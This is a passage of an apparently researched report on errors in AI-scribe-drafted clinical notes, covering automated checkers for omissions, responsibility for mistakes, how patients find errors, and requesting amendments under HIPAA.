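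Even those figures overstate what to expect in a clinic, where there is no intact copy to compare with. Given one note at a time, the version that had scored highest on omissions flagged 8.3% of the notes that had an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones. Two other versions flagged more than 40% of the notes that had an omission, but also about a third of the complete ones.

Language models probably miss omissions for a reason similar to the one that would be expected to trouble human readers. A model works by relating pieces of text, and a gap contains no text to relate. Earlier research by Fu and colleagues found that models often missed deletions even when given both the original and the edited document. The models did better when the researchers put a marker where each deletion had been. This wouldn't help with checking a scribe's draft, because anyone who could place the marker would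 already have found the omission.

Telling the checker to look for omissions helps only a little. Fox and colleagues included their own commercial checker in the test. Its instructions contained the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line did not improve the results. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised the share of flawed notes flagged to 25.6%, but the checker also flagged 12.1% of the complete notes.

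It worked better to have the checker first list the facts established in the transcript and then look for each one in the draft. This replaces the vague question "is anything missing?" with specific ones, such as "does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" The team tried both a separate check for each fact and one long prompt covering the whole procedure. They also ran the checkers on 261 of the scribe drafts from their audit, 87 of which had a confirmed omission.

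| Checker | Test notes with an omission flagged | Complete test notes flagged | Scribe drafts with an omission flagged | Scribe drafts with no confirmed error flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary checker | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Separate check for each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| List and checks in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

The separate checks cost about 45 cents a note, compared with 5 cents for the single prompt, but they show the doctor which fact is missing. The single prompt produces only a low score, so the doctor has to search the note. When the separate checks flagged a scribe draft with an omission that the audit had confirmed, they identified the missing fact about three-quarters of the time.

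Both methods flagged a far larger share of the scribe drafts than of the test notes, and many of the flagged drafts had no confirmed error. Some of those flags may have been right, because the audit used a strict standard and rejected many possible omissions. But a doctor who gets a warning on nearly half of all accurate drafts will soon stop reading the warnings. After the team made the single prompt less sensitive, it flagged 32.2% of the scribe drafts with an omission and 5.2% of those with no confirmed error.

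Suppose a clinic uses that version on 1,000 drafts, of which 150 have an omission, close to the rate in the Fox audit. The checker would flag about 48 of the 150, along with about 44 of the other drafts. Roughly half of its warnings would be correct, and about 100 drafts with an omission would reach the doctor without a warning. The checker would help a doctor who still reads every draft, but it could do harm if doctors assumed that a draft without a warning was complete.

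The separate checks flagged none of the 57 test notes in which a fact was missing from one place but still appeared in full elsewhere. They were also weak at catching fabrications, because adding a false statement doesn't remove any of the facts on the list. A clinic that used these checks would need a second checker for false statements.

A checker that compares the draft with the transcript cannot correct a faulty transcript. If speech recognition turned "I don't smoke" into "I do smoke", the draft and the transcript would agree. The checker also needs the transcript, so a clinic that deletes transcripts after signature, as NHS England suggests it can, has to run the check before deleting them.

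### Who should answer for the scribe's mistakes

There is a good case for leaving responsibility with the person who signs. The clinician heard the conversation, examined the patient and can judge which missing details matter. The software receives only sound, so it can't detect that the patient shook their head or winced. Correcting a draft can take seconds, while correcting a signed note may involve a formal request and letters to everyone who received a copy. The signature also shows the patient and the next doctor who vouched for the note. Without it, text that no human had approved could enter the record.

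One objection to making the signer responsible for every error is that some errors are built into the product. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, all 53 findings of a missing diagnosis came from one of the three scribes, and they occurred in both of the note formats tested. Every doctor using that scribe would have to put the diagnosis back at visit after visit, while the company could probably fix the problem once for everyone. Similarly, if a scribe makes up a name when the audio is unclear, the developer could make it leave a blank instead. The company has less reason to fix such errors if only the signer is responsible for them.

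Most vendor agreements leave consent, notification and compliance to the health organisation, according to Baker Donelson. The three state laws also place their duties on clinicians or the organisations they work for, and none of their provisions on AI documentation requires a vendor to fix a recurring fault.

Under a separate Rhode Island law on mental health care, passed in the same month, licensed professionals are not responsible for system designs, algorithms or outputs that the vendor controls, Nixon Peabody reports. The law allows AI for administrative support and requires written consent when it is used in recorded therapy sessions. A therapist who uses a scribe may therefore have to review the note for accuracy under one law but not be responsible for the vendor's output under the other. It is unclear how the two laws apply together, especially when the therapist has signed a note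 that contains a fabrication.

Careful review also uses up time that the scribe was supposed to save. Rotenstein and colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic institutions, including 1,809 who adopted scribes. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports that adoption was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight hours of scheduled appointments. For a doctor who sees 20 patients in that time, the saving is 48 seconds per patient. That saving is net of any checking the clinicians already did, so spending one more minute on each note would more than cancel it.

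Other results suggest that clinicians may have more time to review the draft. Meijer and de Jong found about 30% less documentation time per visit in their cardiology clinic. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a meta-analysis of 14 studies that found a moderate reduction in documentation workload, although the results varied widely and the studies were generally of low quality. The time saved also depends on what the AI scribe is compared with. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a study in which emergency physicians typed more and spent longer on their notes with an AI scribe than with a human one.

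Studies of AI-drafted messages point to the same trade-off. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes research in which drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per message, but reviewing them may offset the gain. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary details in the drafts can leave physicians with more editing to do.

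Employers partly determine whether doctors can use the saved time to check their notes. A multisite study cited in *Beyond Time Saved* found that weekly visits rose modestly as documentation time fell. If a clinic fills the saved time with extra appointments, its doctors will have more drafts to review and no more time to review them.

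## Finding the error as a patient

Once a clinician has signed an AI-drafted note, the patient is often the only other person who can compare it with the conversation. Most patients in the United States and England can now read their notes online, but many don't, and those who do will miss some mistakes.

### How to see the note

American patients usually read their notes through a patient portal, their clinic or hospital's secure website or app. In 2024, 95% of US hospitals let patients view clinical notes electronically, according to *Patient Engagement Capabilities Among Hospitals* (2025) from ASTP, the federal office responsible for health information technology.

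Not everyone who has this access uses it. *Individuals' Access and Use of Patient Portals and Smartphone Health Apps, 2024* (Richwine, 2025) analysed a national survey of 7,278 adults. Providers or insurers had offered online records to 77% of them, and 65% had opened their records at least once in the past year. Among those who had opened their records, 82% of people whose clinician had encouraged them to use the portal looked at clinical notes, compared with 57% of the rest. These figures imply that about half of American adults read at least one note online that year. The share of notes that patients read may well be lower, because someone who opened one note out of ten counts as a reader.

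Patients may also need to look in more than one place. In the same survey, 59% had records in several portals, and only 7% used an app to combine them.

According to NHS England Digital's *GP health records in the App*, all GP surgeries in England must give patients online access to new entries in their record, including the free text. In the NHS App, the patient selects "Appointments", then "Appointment notes and other updates", and continues past a notice about sensitive information. The NHS's *Viewing appointment notes and other updates*, which gives these steps, advises anyone who finds wrong or missing information to contact the surgery.

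The NHS App doesn't show a patient's whole record. Under NHS England's *Access to patient records through the NHS App* (2022), access is automatic only from the age of 16, and a patient who changes surgery can no longer see entries from the old one. A GP can also hide an entry that could cause serious harm, and only some patients can see hospital letters. To see what is missing, the patient can make a subject access request, a legal request for a copy of their personal data. The surgery has up to a month to answer. The request also covers the recording of the visit, if it still exists.

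### What patients found before AI scribes

Patients were finding mistakes in their visit notes long before AI scribes drafted them. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors*, surveyed patients of three American health systems in 2017. Of the 22,889 who had read at least one note in the past year, 21.1% had found something they considered a mistake, not counting typing errors, and another 13.1% weren't sure. About two in five of those who had found a mistake, or roughly 9% of all the readers, called it serious.

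The 21.1% is a share of patients, not of notes, so someone who read ten notes and found a mistake in one counts once. Among patients who had read only one note that year, 9.9% reported a mistake, compared with 27.0% of those who had read four or more. The 9.9% is the closest the survey comes to an error rate per note, but patients were asked about mistakes they had ever found, so some may have reported one from an older note. Neither figure is comparable with the error rates for uncorrected AI drafts.

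Bell and colleagues could classify 356 of the mistakes that patients called very serious. Of these, 27.5% involved diagnoses, 23.9% medical history, and 14.0% medicines or allergies. Physical examinations accounted for 6.7%, and some of these patients said the examination had never happened. Notes recording advice or discussions that patients said had not taken place also accounted for 6.7%.

Bell and colleagues suggest that templates may be one cause of these fabrications, because they can fill in a complete examination unless the clinician removes the parts they did not do. The study did not check the patients' reports against the records, and some reports may have reflected disagreements rather than errors. Only 21.7% of the people invited took part, and most participants were white and well educated.

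British surveys produced similar figures from broader questions. In *Patients' Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors*, Lear, Freise and colleagues (2022) surveyed 445 users of a portal centred on north-west London, and 17.8% had noticed errors. Many of these were wrong addresses or muddled appointments, which have little to do with how doctors write notes. Others were more alarming, including a cancer diagnosis for a patient who didn't have cancer. In *Assessment of Patients' Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information*, 12.4% of 210 patients had found errors.

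Healthwatch England, the statutory body that represents patients, had a polling company interview 1,800 adults from the general public in March 2025 for *The extent and impact of inaccurate NHS patient records* (2025). Of these adults, 23% had noticed inaccuracies or missing details in their medical records. Among those who had, 29% said a diagnosed condition was missing and 29% said important history was missing. In the same group, 26% reported wrong personal details, 16% reported wrong details about medicines, and 9% said their records listed a condition they did not have.

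Some gaps may not be errors, because the NHS App shows only part of the GP record, usually going back to November 2023. The full record may contain the information that seems to be missing.

Among people who had noticed a problem, 13% said they had missed an important test or treatment because of it. About 40 people (10%) said they had received incorrect or inappropriate medication, but nobody checked their accounts. Only 17% said the problem had not affected them.

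The two largest surveys found opposite age patterns in who notices errors. In the Healthwatch poll, 33% of people aged 18 to 24 had noticed inaccuracies, compared with 17% of those over 65. In the American survey by Bell and colleagues, the corresponding figures were 11.2% and 22.8%. One likely reason is that the American survey counted only people who had read their notes, while Healthwatch asked everyone. Older people probably have more in their records that could be wrong, but younger people may be more likely to read them.

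### What patients find in AI-drafted notes

There is much less evidence from patients about AI-drafted notes, and it is mostly individual stories. Healthwatch England began looking into scribes after patients told its local branches that the software was causing errors in their records. Its *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) used a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults from April 2026. The published results cover awareness and attitudes, not how many people had found errors. Healthwatch relied for that topic on a separate survey that anyone could choose to answer, which produced 44 stories.

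A health professional found a wrong diagnosis in the summary of their own appointment. The clinic eventually corrected it and called it a typo. A patient with a communication disability read AI-generated notes in the NHS App that matched neither their memory of the appointment nor what they had meant to say. But another patient found a clinic letter more accurate than some earlier ones.

More cases emerged in August 2026, when the Guardian reported on Healthwatch's concerns. According to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, one patient was told they had demyelination, the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. The test result had read "null demyelination", but the scribe dropped the word "null". Another scribe replaced a prescribed drug with a similarly named one. A third wrote that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac,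 which the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned.

The Next Web describes these errors as real sentences that the software got slightly wrong, rather than hallucinations. That description fits the missing "null" but not the Prozac advice, which nothing in the consultation supported.

Stories like these show that a type of error can get past the clinician and reach a patient. They can also show how somebody noticed it, which helps other patients know where to look. But they can't show how common such errors are. People with a bad experience have more reason to answer a voluntary survey, which would make scribes look worse, but errors that nobody noticed can't become stories, which would make scribes look better. We can't tell from 44 stories which effect is larger.

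A story also usually can't establish that the software was to blame. A clinician may have introduced the mistake while editing the draft, or the scribe may have copied it from the existing record. Healthwatch considers it unclear whether scribes lead to more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians' own notes. This makes little practical difference to a patient. *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* (The New York Times, 2026) advises checking every note, because people make mistakes in them too.

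### What to check first

A patient with only a few minutes should start with the entries most likely to affect treatment. The table gives an example of each kind. Most of the examples come from notes that people wrote, but AI scribes make the same types of error. The invented examination comes from AusDoc's *Doctors using AI scribes say hallucinations are ‘frequent’*, which describes errors that Australian doctors found in their scribes' work. The reversed symptom comes from *Users’ Experiences With Online Access to Electronic Health Records*, a survey of patients who read their records online.

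| Entry | What to look for | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Wrong name or dose, or a drug the patient no longer takes | A dose that was wrong by a factor of ten, which another doctor was using for an infusion | Bell and colleagues |
| Allergies | A missing allergy, or one the patient doesn't have | No mention of an allergy that had caused anaphylaxis, in a patient about to have an operation | Bell and colleagues |
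| Diagnoses | A condition the patient doesn't have, or a missing one | "DCIS", an early form of breast cancer, recorded as "disseminated cancer" | Bell and colleagues |
| Negations | A "no" or "not" that is missing or shouldn't be there | A note of no rectal bleeding in a patient who had it | *Users’ Experiences With Online Access to Electronic Health Records* |
| Examinations | Findings from an examination that never happened | A complete neurological examination invented by the scribe | AusDoc |
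| Next steps | Missing tests, prescriptions, referrals or warnings | No mention of the consultant's instruction to seek a repeat prescription for migraine medicine | The Next Web |

Patients can easily misread the way doctors write negations. "Denies chest pain" usually means only that the patient said no when the doctor asked about it. Such an entry can still be wrong. One patient told Bell and colleagues that a cardiologist kept writing that they "deny" symptoms they had never been asked about.

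Patients should also check that the note describes the right person and the right side of the body. Of the 356 very serious mistakes that Bell and colleagues classified, 23 involved another patient's information and 12 confused left and right. Patients should look for the same fact in more than one place, because some found the correct dose of a medicine in one part of a note and the wrong dose in another.

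When a note summarises a test, the patient can often compare the summary with the original report. One American patient discovered this way that a pathology report listed three cancerous lymph nodes, while the summary their doctor had read listed two. The third node changed the treatment options. Another patient had been advised to end a pregnancy because an embryo sac supposedly measured 25 mm and appeared empty, but the ultrasound report gave the size as 2.5 mm. The same comparison would have exposed the missing "null".

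Patients can catch omissions by writing down the agreed next steps straight after the appointment, before reading the note, and then checking that the note includes each one. American notes usually list these steps under "treatment plan" or "plan of care", according to OpenNotes' patient guide *How to use artificial intelligence (AI) and large language models (LLMs)*. A chatbot can explain an unfamiliar term, but it can't confirm that an examination described in the note, such as a reflex test, took place.

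### Who is least likely to find an error

Some patients can't check their notes for errors because they have no internet access or can't use their portal. One person told Lear and colleagues that the London portal didn't work with screen readers, which read text aloud for blind people. A relative can sometimes check instead. In Richwine's survey, 51% of people who cared for someone or made medical decisions for them had opened that person's online record, up from 24% in 2020.

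Many patients also don't know whether their clinician used a scribe. In Healthwatch England's 2026 poll, nearly 90% of the 2,795 people who had attended an appointment in the past year were not aware of a scribe. Some of their clinicians wouldn't have used one, and estimates of scribe use among British GPs vary too widely to show how many of these patients had an AI-drafted note without realising it.

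NHS England expects clinicians to tell patients at the start of the session that they are using an AI scribe, and some American states require disclosure by law. But patients can still misunderstand what they are told. One person told Healthwatch that their father thought the explanation meant he would be talking to another doctor.

Patients can check a note without knowing that an AI scribe drafted it, but those who know can look for invented examinations and ask about the recording before the clinic deletes it. Bell and colleagues describe patients who read about a conversation that had never happened and concluded that the clinician was lying. Patients who know about the scribe may also consider that the software made the error.

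The software may be more likely to misunderstand people with a speech difference or another first language, and they may also be less able to spot the resulting errors. The New York Times reports evidence that transcription errors are more common for non-native English speakers. A reprint in the Oman Observer also describes a small 2024 study in which all four transcription programs tested were less accurate for Black patients than for white patients. GPs in *Ambient scribe in general practice* found that summaries tended to be worse when a patient switched between languages.

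The same patients report fewer errors. In the American survey, people who mainly spoke a language other than English or Spanish at home were 40% less likely to report a serious mistake than those who mainly spoke English. Spanish speakers showed no clear difference, but there were only 75 of them. In London, native English speakers were more likely than other patients to want to report an error rather than do nothing. That estimate is very imprecise because only 16 of the 445 patients would have done nothing.

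When an AI scribe has translated a consultation, NHS England suggests that someone who understands the language may need to check the translation. This could catch errors that neither the doctor nor the patient would notice.

Bell and colleagues found that 25.6% of patients with a master's or doctoral degree had noticed a mistake in their notes, compared with 12.0% of those who had not studied beyond high school. Among people who worked in health care, 30.9% had noticed one, compared with 19.4% of everyone else. Health workers are probably better at recognising mistakes, since there is no obvious reason their notes would contain so many more. Even among the self-selected portal users in London, only 40.7% said they definitely understood what they read.

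Sicker patients are a partial exception. Those in fair or poor health were almost twice as likely as healthier patients to report a serious mistake, even after Bell and colleagues adjusted for how many notes each patient had read. That is encouraging, because an error could do these patients more harm. They may also have more errors to find. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 35% of GPs who used a scribe said complex medical histories led to more mistakes.

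### Should patients be the last check?

The best argument for involving patients is that they can recognise errors that look normal to a clinician, such as the line about Prozac, so they are likely to catch some mistakes that the same doctor would miss on a second review. Bell and colleagues recommend inviting patients to report the mistakes they consider very serious.

The Next Web objects that this leaves the final check to the person "least equipped" to know what the note should contain. That is too sweeping, since nobody is better placed than the patient to know whether an examination took place, but it fits the demyelination case. A patient who reads that they have nerve damage has little reason to suspect a missing word, and may believe the diagnosis for weeks.

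A larger weakness is the number of steps between an error and its correction. Suppose 100 signed notes each contain a serious error. If patients open half of the notes, notice half of the errors in them and report half of those, the clinic will learn of 12 or 13. The first proportion roughly matches American portal use, and the other two are guesses. Still, *Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records* (Hagström, Kharko and Hägglund, 2026) cites surveys in which many patients who noticed errors took no action.

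Patients can be a good extra check, but a clinic can't rely on them to make up for a clinician's careless review before signing. If it did, more errors would remain in the records of people who don't read English well or don't read their notes at all. Healthwatch wants national standards on what clinicians must check and how. In its 2026 poll, 69% of people said they would be more comfortable with scribes if professionals clearly committed to checking the output.

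Patients also need a practical way to report the errors they find. Sweden's national portal let patients comment on their notes from 2015 to 2021, and in the Uppsala region they could share the comments with staff. Patients had to switch the function on each time they logged in, and staff had no legal duty to read the comments. Only 659 patients in a region of about 400,000 people shared comments. Of the 1,655 comments with meaningful content, 35.7% were about perceived inaccuracies, such as a note that named the right foot instead of the left. More than half were not about the note. Some patients asked for medication, and a few mentioned suicidal thoughts.

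Hagström and colleagues recommend separating comments about the note from other requests and making clear what each channel is for. Healthwatch proposes that clinics using AI scribes tell patients when they book whom to contact if they find an error.

Even a clear report doesn't always lead to a correction. Some of the American patients had their notes corrected almost immediately. Others tried for months or never heard back. A patient who gets no answer to an informal message can make a formal request.

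## Asking for an amendment under HIPAA in the United States

Under HIPAA, a provider normally has 60 days to answer a patient's request for an amendment, and any refusal must be in writing. The procedure is in section 164.526 of *Security and Privacy* (2000), part of the Code of Federal Regulations. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has not changed the section's wording since issuing it in 2000. HHS explained its choices in a commentary in the Federal Register (2000), the government's official journal.

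*Requests to Amend a Medical or Dental Record*, by Murray and Cahill, gives an example of why a patient might need an amendment. A man tells a clinician that he has about five alcoholic drinks a week, but the clinician records five a day. Other clinicians receive the note and start referring to his daily drinking, until he finds the source of the mistake. An AI scribe could easily make the same error.

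### Who can ask, and about which records

The patient or a *personal representative*, someone with legal authority to make healthcare decisions for the patient, can make the request. A child's representative is usually a parent, and an executor can act for a patient who has died. A daughter who helps her father use his patient portal doesn't automatically have this authority, but she can help him write his own request. A provider can decline to deal with a representative if it reasonably believes that the person may be abusing or endangering the patient and that dealing with them is not in the patient's best interest.

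The patient sends the request to a covered entity, which is a health plan, a clearinghouse, or a provider that sends health information electronically for transactions such as insurance claims. Most American hospitals and clinics are covered entities, but a small practice that takes only cash may not be.

The right to request an amendment applies to the designated record set, which for a provider always includes medical and billing records, along with any other records it uses to make decisions about patients. If a note records the wrong amount of drinking and this leads to a code for alcohol misuse, the patient can ask the clinic to amend both the note and the code.

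HIPAA sets no time limit on requesting an amendment. Some organisations wanted to exempt information more than two years old, but HHS refused because old entries can still affect decisions. A patient can therefore ask for an amendment to a ten-year-old note if the provider still has it.

### What to put in the request

A provider can require a written request and a reason for the change, but only if it tells patients in advance. It can then ignore a request that doesn't meet these requirements, as HHS explained in the Federal Register. If the provider hasn't announced any requirements, a phone call should be enough.

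HHS spelled out these conditions because some organisations feared a large number of trivial requests. Some commenters also wanted to limit the right to patients who had verifiable information or another way to convince the provider, but HHS did not add that condition. Patients don't need the recording or any other proof to make a request, although evidence may affect the outcome.

Providers often ask for more than the rule mentions. Murray and Cahill, who work for a malpractice insurer, tell practices that the patient must sign and date the request and address it to the practitioner who wrote the entry. Hoag, a California health system, warns in its *Request to Amend or Addend Medical Records* (2025) that it will deny incomplete forms. The rule does not list a missing signature or an empty box as grounds for refusal, so a patient could reasonably challenge a denial based on that alone, though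 completing the form is quicker.

A useful request identifies the entry, quotes the error and gives the correct information. The man in the example could write: "The note of 20 February records five drinks a day. I told the doctor I have about five a week. Please amend the note and any other record that repeats the figure." He doesn't have to know whether an AI scribe made the mistake. If he knows the clinic used one, mentioning it may prompt staff to check the transcript while they still have it.

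### How long the provider has to answer

Suppose the man's appointment was on 20 February and the clinic receives his request on 1 March. The 60 days run from the day the clinic receives the request, so proof of delivery is worth keeping. The table shows the legal deadlines alongside two possible deletion dates for the recording. According to The New York Times, UCLA Health keeps scribe recordings for 14 days, while Microsoft keeps its scribe's recordings for up to 90 days.

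| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 February | The scribe records the appointment |
| 1 March | The clinic receives the request |
| 6 March | A recording with a 14-day limit expires |
| 30 April | The clinic must answer or tell the patient in writing that it needs more time |
| 21 May | A recording with a 90-day limit expires |
| 30 May | The clinic must answer if it has extended the deadline |

To extend the deadline, the clinic must write to the patient by 30 April, explain the delay and give a date for its decision. That date can be no later than 30 May, and the clinic can't extend it again. HHS added the extension after organisations complained that 60 days was too short, but expected 60 days to be enough in most cases.

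If the clinic hasn't answered by 30 May, it has broken the rule, but the amendment does not take effect automatically. The patient has to press the clinic for an answer or file a complaint.

The amendment rule doesn't require the clinic to keep the recording while it considers the request. With a 14-day retention limit, the recording would be gone less than a week after the request arrived. A patient who thinks the recording will settle the matter should ask the clinic to keep it as soon as they notice the error.

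### When the provider can refuse

The rule allows providers to refuse a request on four grounds but doesn't require them to. HHS confirmed that providers can amend an entry even if they believe it is accurate and complete.

*The provider did not create the information.* A clinic can refuse to amend a hospital's report and leave the patient to ask the hospital. But the clinic must consider the request if the patient gives a reasonable basis for believing that the hospital can no longer act on it, for example because it has closed.

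*The information is not in the designated record set.* This might apply to a file that a hospital uses only to review the quality of its doctors' work.

*The patient would have no right to inspect the information.* This includes material a provider has compiled for a lawsuit and psychotherapy notes, which a mental health professional keeps separate from the rest of the record. An AI-drafted therapy note in the patient's ordinary chart is not separate, so a therapist should not be able to refuse to amend it on this basis.

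A provider can refuse an amendment if it judges the information to be accurate and complete. HHS expects reasonable accuracy, not perfection. Providers will probably use this ground most often when refusing to amend AI-drafted notes, because the other three rarely apply to a note that the clinic's own doctor has signed.

A provider can't refuse just because an error seems harmless. HHS's original proposal would have allowed that, but the government removed the provision in January 2000, according to FindLaw's *Corrections To Proposed Privacy Rule*. The clinic in the example can't refuse by arguing that the man's drinking is irrelevant to his treatment.

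### What happens if the provider agrees

A provider that accepts a request must identify the affected records in the designated record set and attach the amendment or a link to it. If a scribe's error in a note has also reached a letter and a billing code, the provider must amend those too.

If the provider accepts the request, it must make the amendment and tell the patient before the deadline for answering. It must also ask the patient who else needs to know and get the patient's permission to notify them. If it accepts only part of the request, it must refuse the rest in writing.

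These minimum requirements don't make the provider put the correct information next to the error, explain why it agreed to the amendment, or admit that the original was wrong. Patients should check the amended note in their portal and ask for a clearer amendment if the link is easy to miss.

### Why the right is to "amend"

HHS originally proposed a right to have information amended or corrected. Many commenters objected that "correction" implied deletion and that providers might remove parts of the record as they saw fit. They wanted the original text kept for later clinicians and for lawsuits. HHS agreed and dropped the word "correction" to make clear that providers do not have to delete anything.

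They can still delete information if record-keeping laws allow it. HHS gave the example of a patient whose record contains someone else's X-ray. The hospital can replace the X-ray, or mark it as misfiled and note where to find the right one. HHS intended "amendment" to cover both. State law may be stricter. The commentary quotes a Hawaiian law under which an addition must not "erase or obliterate" any of the original.

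The original text shows what a doctor knew at the time only if later readers can tell who made the amendment and when. Commenters suggested requiring a date and a physician's signature on amendments, but HHS considered this an unnecessary burden and left both optional. This was a weakness in the rule even before AI scribes. If neither the note nor the amendment has a clear author and date, it may be hard to tell later whether a doctor relied on the error or had already seen the correction.

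Some commenters also worried that patients would be able to rewrite their own records. HHS replied that patients can ask for a change but can't make it themselves or decide the outcome. Murray and Cahill show why this matters with the example of a patient whose note says they strained their back while gardening. At a follow-up, the patient insists that the injury happened at work and wants the note changed. The patient may be correcting a real mistake, or may want the compensation that a work injury can bring.

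### What happens if the provider refuses

A refusal must be in plain language and give the reason. It must also explain how the patient can submit a statement of disagreement and how to complain to the provider or to HHS. For complaints to the provider, it must include the name or title and phone number of a person or office to contact.

A *statement of disagreement* is the patient's written objection to the refusal. The provider can set a reasonable limit on its length and can write a rebuttal, but must send the patient a copy. The provider must then attach or link the original request, the refusal, the patient's statement and any rebuttal to the disputed entry.

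Whenever the provider later discloses the disputed information, it must include these documents or an accurate summary of them. The provider chooses which to send, so the next doctor may never see the patient's own words. Putting the main point in the first sentence, such as "I have about five drinks a week, not five a day", makes a summary more likely to include it.

Patients who don't want to write a statement can ask the provider to include the amendment request and the refusal with future disclosures. If they do neither, the provider can send out the disputed entry without any sign that it was challenged. Murray and Cahill advise practices to include the request and refusal even when the patient doesn't ask, which the rule doesn't require.

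A statement of disagreement does not change copies the provider has already sent. Some commenters wanted providers to tell earlier recipients about refused requests too. HHS decided that the burden of this would outweigh the benefit, because a provider that refuses a request generally believes the information is right.

### Complaints, appeals and lawsuits

The amendment rule doesn't let patients appeal a refusal to an outside reviewer. Under the rule on access to records, however, if a provider withholds a record because it believes access would endanger someone, the patient can have another health professional review the decision. The provider chooses the reviewer, who can't have taken part in the original decision.

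Patients who ask for an amendment don't get even this internal review. The doctor who signed the note may also be the person who decides whether it is wrong. Murray and Cahill advise practices to have patients send requests to whoever wrote the entry, and Hoag's form describes an amendment as a change made by the author. The author may well remember the appointment best, but if AI drafted the note, they already missed the error when they signed it.

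A patient can complain to HHS's Office for Civil Rights. HHS can easily check whether a provider answered on time and included the required information in its refusal, but it is much less able to determine what the man in the example said about his drinking. Its best-known enforcement campaign on patients' rights, which began in 2019, concerns providers that withheld records or took too long to hand them over. That campaign gives little indication of how HHS would treat a refused amendment.

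Patients can't sue a provider under HIPAA for refusing an amendment, because federal courts have consistently held that the law gives individuals no right to sue over violations. A patient may have a claim under state law, such as malpractice if the error led to harm, but pursuing it takes much more work than getting a record corrected.

The amendment rule also doesn't require providers to look for unreported errors. It applies when a patient requests an amendment or another covered entity sends notice of one. Separate HIPAA security rules require providers to protect the "integrity" of electronic records, but this means preventing unauthorised changes or destruction, so a note that was wrong when the doctor signed it can still meet the standard.

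### How the rule applies to AI drafts

The amendment rule clearly covers signed AI-drafted notes. The position is less certain for the material behind them.

| Question | Answer | Is it settled? |
|---|---|---|
| Can a patient ask to amend a signed AI-drafted note? | Yes, because it is part of the medical record | Yes |
| Can a hospital refuse because its vendor's software wrote the note? | No, if the vendor is a business associate | Yes |
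| Who has to answer the request? | The provider, although its contract may let the vendor handle requests on its behalf | Yes |
| Does an unsigned draft belong to the designated record set? | Probably, if clinicians can see it in the chart and act on it | No |
| Does a transcript or recording belong to it? | Only if the provider keeps it and uses it to make decisions about patients | The test is settled, but its application to AI scribes is not |

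In 2000, HHS made information created by providers' business associates, including vendors, open to amendment and required providers' contracts with them to allow for amendments. Commenters had pointed out that a provider might refuse to amend information because a contractor had created it, and HHS agreed that this would leave a gap. HHS's *Does the HIPAA Privacy Rule require a business associate to provide individuals ...* confirms that the provider must deal with the patient's request and coordinate any changes with the vendor.

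A scribe that uses the patient's chart could copy a wrong dose from another hospital's medication list into a new note. The clinic created the note, so it should have to consider a request to amend it. But it may be able to refuse to amend the original list, because the other hospital created it. The patient should ask both the clinic and the hospital for amendments, because the scribe could copy the wrong dose again if the list isn't corrected.

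Recordings are the most disputed material. Under HHS guidance from 2002, providers don't have to record conversations or keep recordings after transcription. If they keep recordings and use them to make decisions about a patient, the recordings may be part of the designated record set. HHS gave the example of a health plan that records calls to its advice line, which doesn't have to give members access to the recordings if it uses them only to review customer service.

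Providers tend to treat scribe recordings the same way. UCSF Health tells patients that the recording is a temporary aid outside the designated record set and that they can't have a copy. A court has found that patients have no right to these recordings, according to the AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. The clinic in that case argued that it used the recording only for administrative purposes. The AMA and two Washington State associations supported the clinic, arguing that only the physician's final note is used in providing care.

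That argument is persuasive if the software turns the recording into a draft and nobody listens to it again. It is weaker if a doctor replays the recording to check which dose they agreed on with the patient and then prescribes it, because the doctor has used the recording to make a treatment decision. Storing the file with the vendor doesn't change this, because HHS stated in the Federal Register that a provider's designated record set can include records held by a business associate.

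HHS's commentary also contains a broader test that could help patients. A group of records can qualify if the provider uses it to make decisions about any patients, even if the provider has not used the requesting patient's records. Under this test, a clinic whose doctors regularly consult transcripts when deciding on treatment might have to include all its transcripts. However, HHS wrote this long before AI scribes existed, and a single court ruling does not settle the question nationally. In *Compliance considerations and practical guidance for deploying AI scribes in healthcare*, the law firm Thompson Coburn advises providers to state in their policies whether recordings and draft transcripts are included. Such a policy can't exclude records that meet the legal definition.

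Patients will rarely want to amend the recording itself, because there is nothing to change if it captured the conversation correctly. They are more likely to want it as evidence that the note is wrong, so their main question is whether they can get access to it before it is deleted.

Another clinician might act on an unsigned draft. If a nurse reads the draft in the chart and changes a patient's medicine, the clinic can hardly argue that it played no part in a decision. A draft that only its author can see is more like rough notes.

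### A message to the clinician, or an addendum of your own

Most patients should start with a message to the clinician, as KFF Health News also suggests. For an obvious error, such as a note that names the wrong knee, the clinician can write an addendum the same day. Patients don't have to message the clinician before making a formal request, and can do both at once.

An informal message has no clear legal force, so the clinician may ignore it or say no without giving a reason. However, a portal message is in writing, so it may meet the requirements for a formal request if it asks for a specific change and explains why. Writing "This is a request for amendment under HIPAA" at the top makes it harder for the clinic to treat the message as casual feedback. If an ordinary message gets no useful answer within a week or two, a formal request is the next step.

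In California, patients can also write an addendum of up to 250 words for each item they believe is wrong or incomplete, and have it added to their record. According to Hoag, they have this right even when they can't get the information amended or removed. Hoag uses the same form for amendment and addendum requests.

California's addendum resembles HIPAA's statement of disagreement, but the patient can submit it without waiting for a refusal. The man in the example could put his own account of his drinking on record while the clinic was still considering his request. This is particularly useful when nobody can prove what was said, because he doesn't have to persuade the doctor who signed the note.

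A busy reader may trust the doctor's note over the patient's objection to it. Readers are likely to give more weight to an amendment in which the provider gives the correct figure. A patient in California with a serious error in their record has good reason to ask for both an amendment and the inclusion of their objection.

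## Asking for a correction in Europe, Britain, Canada and Australia

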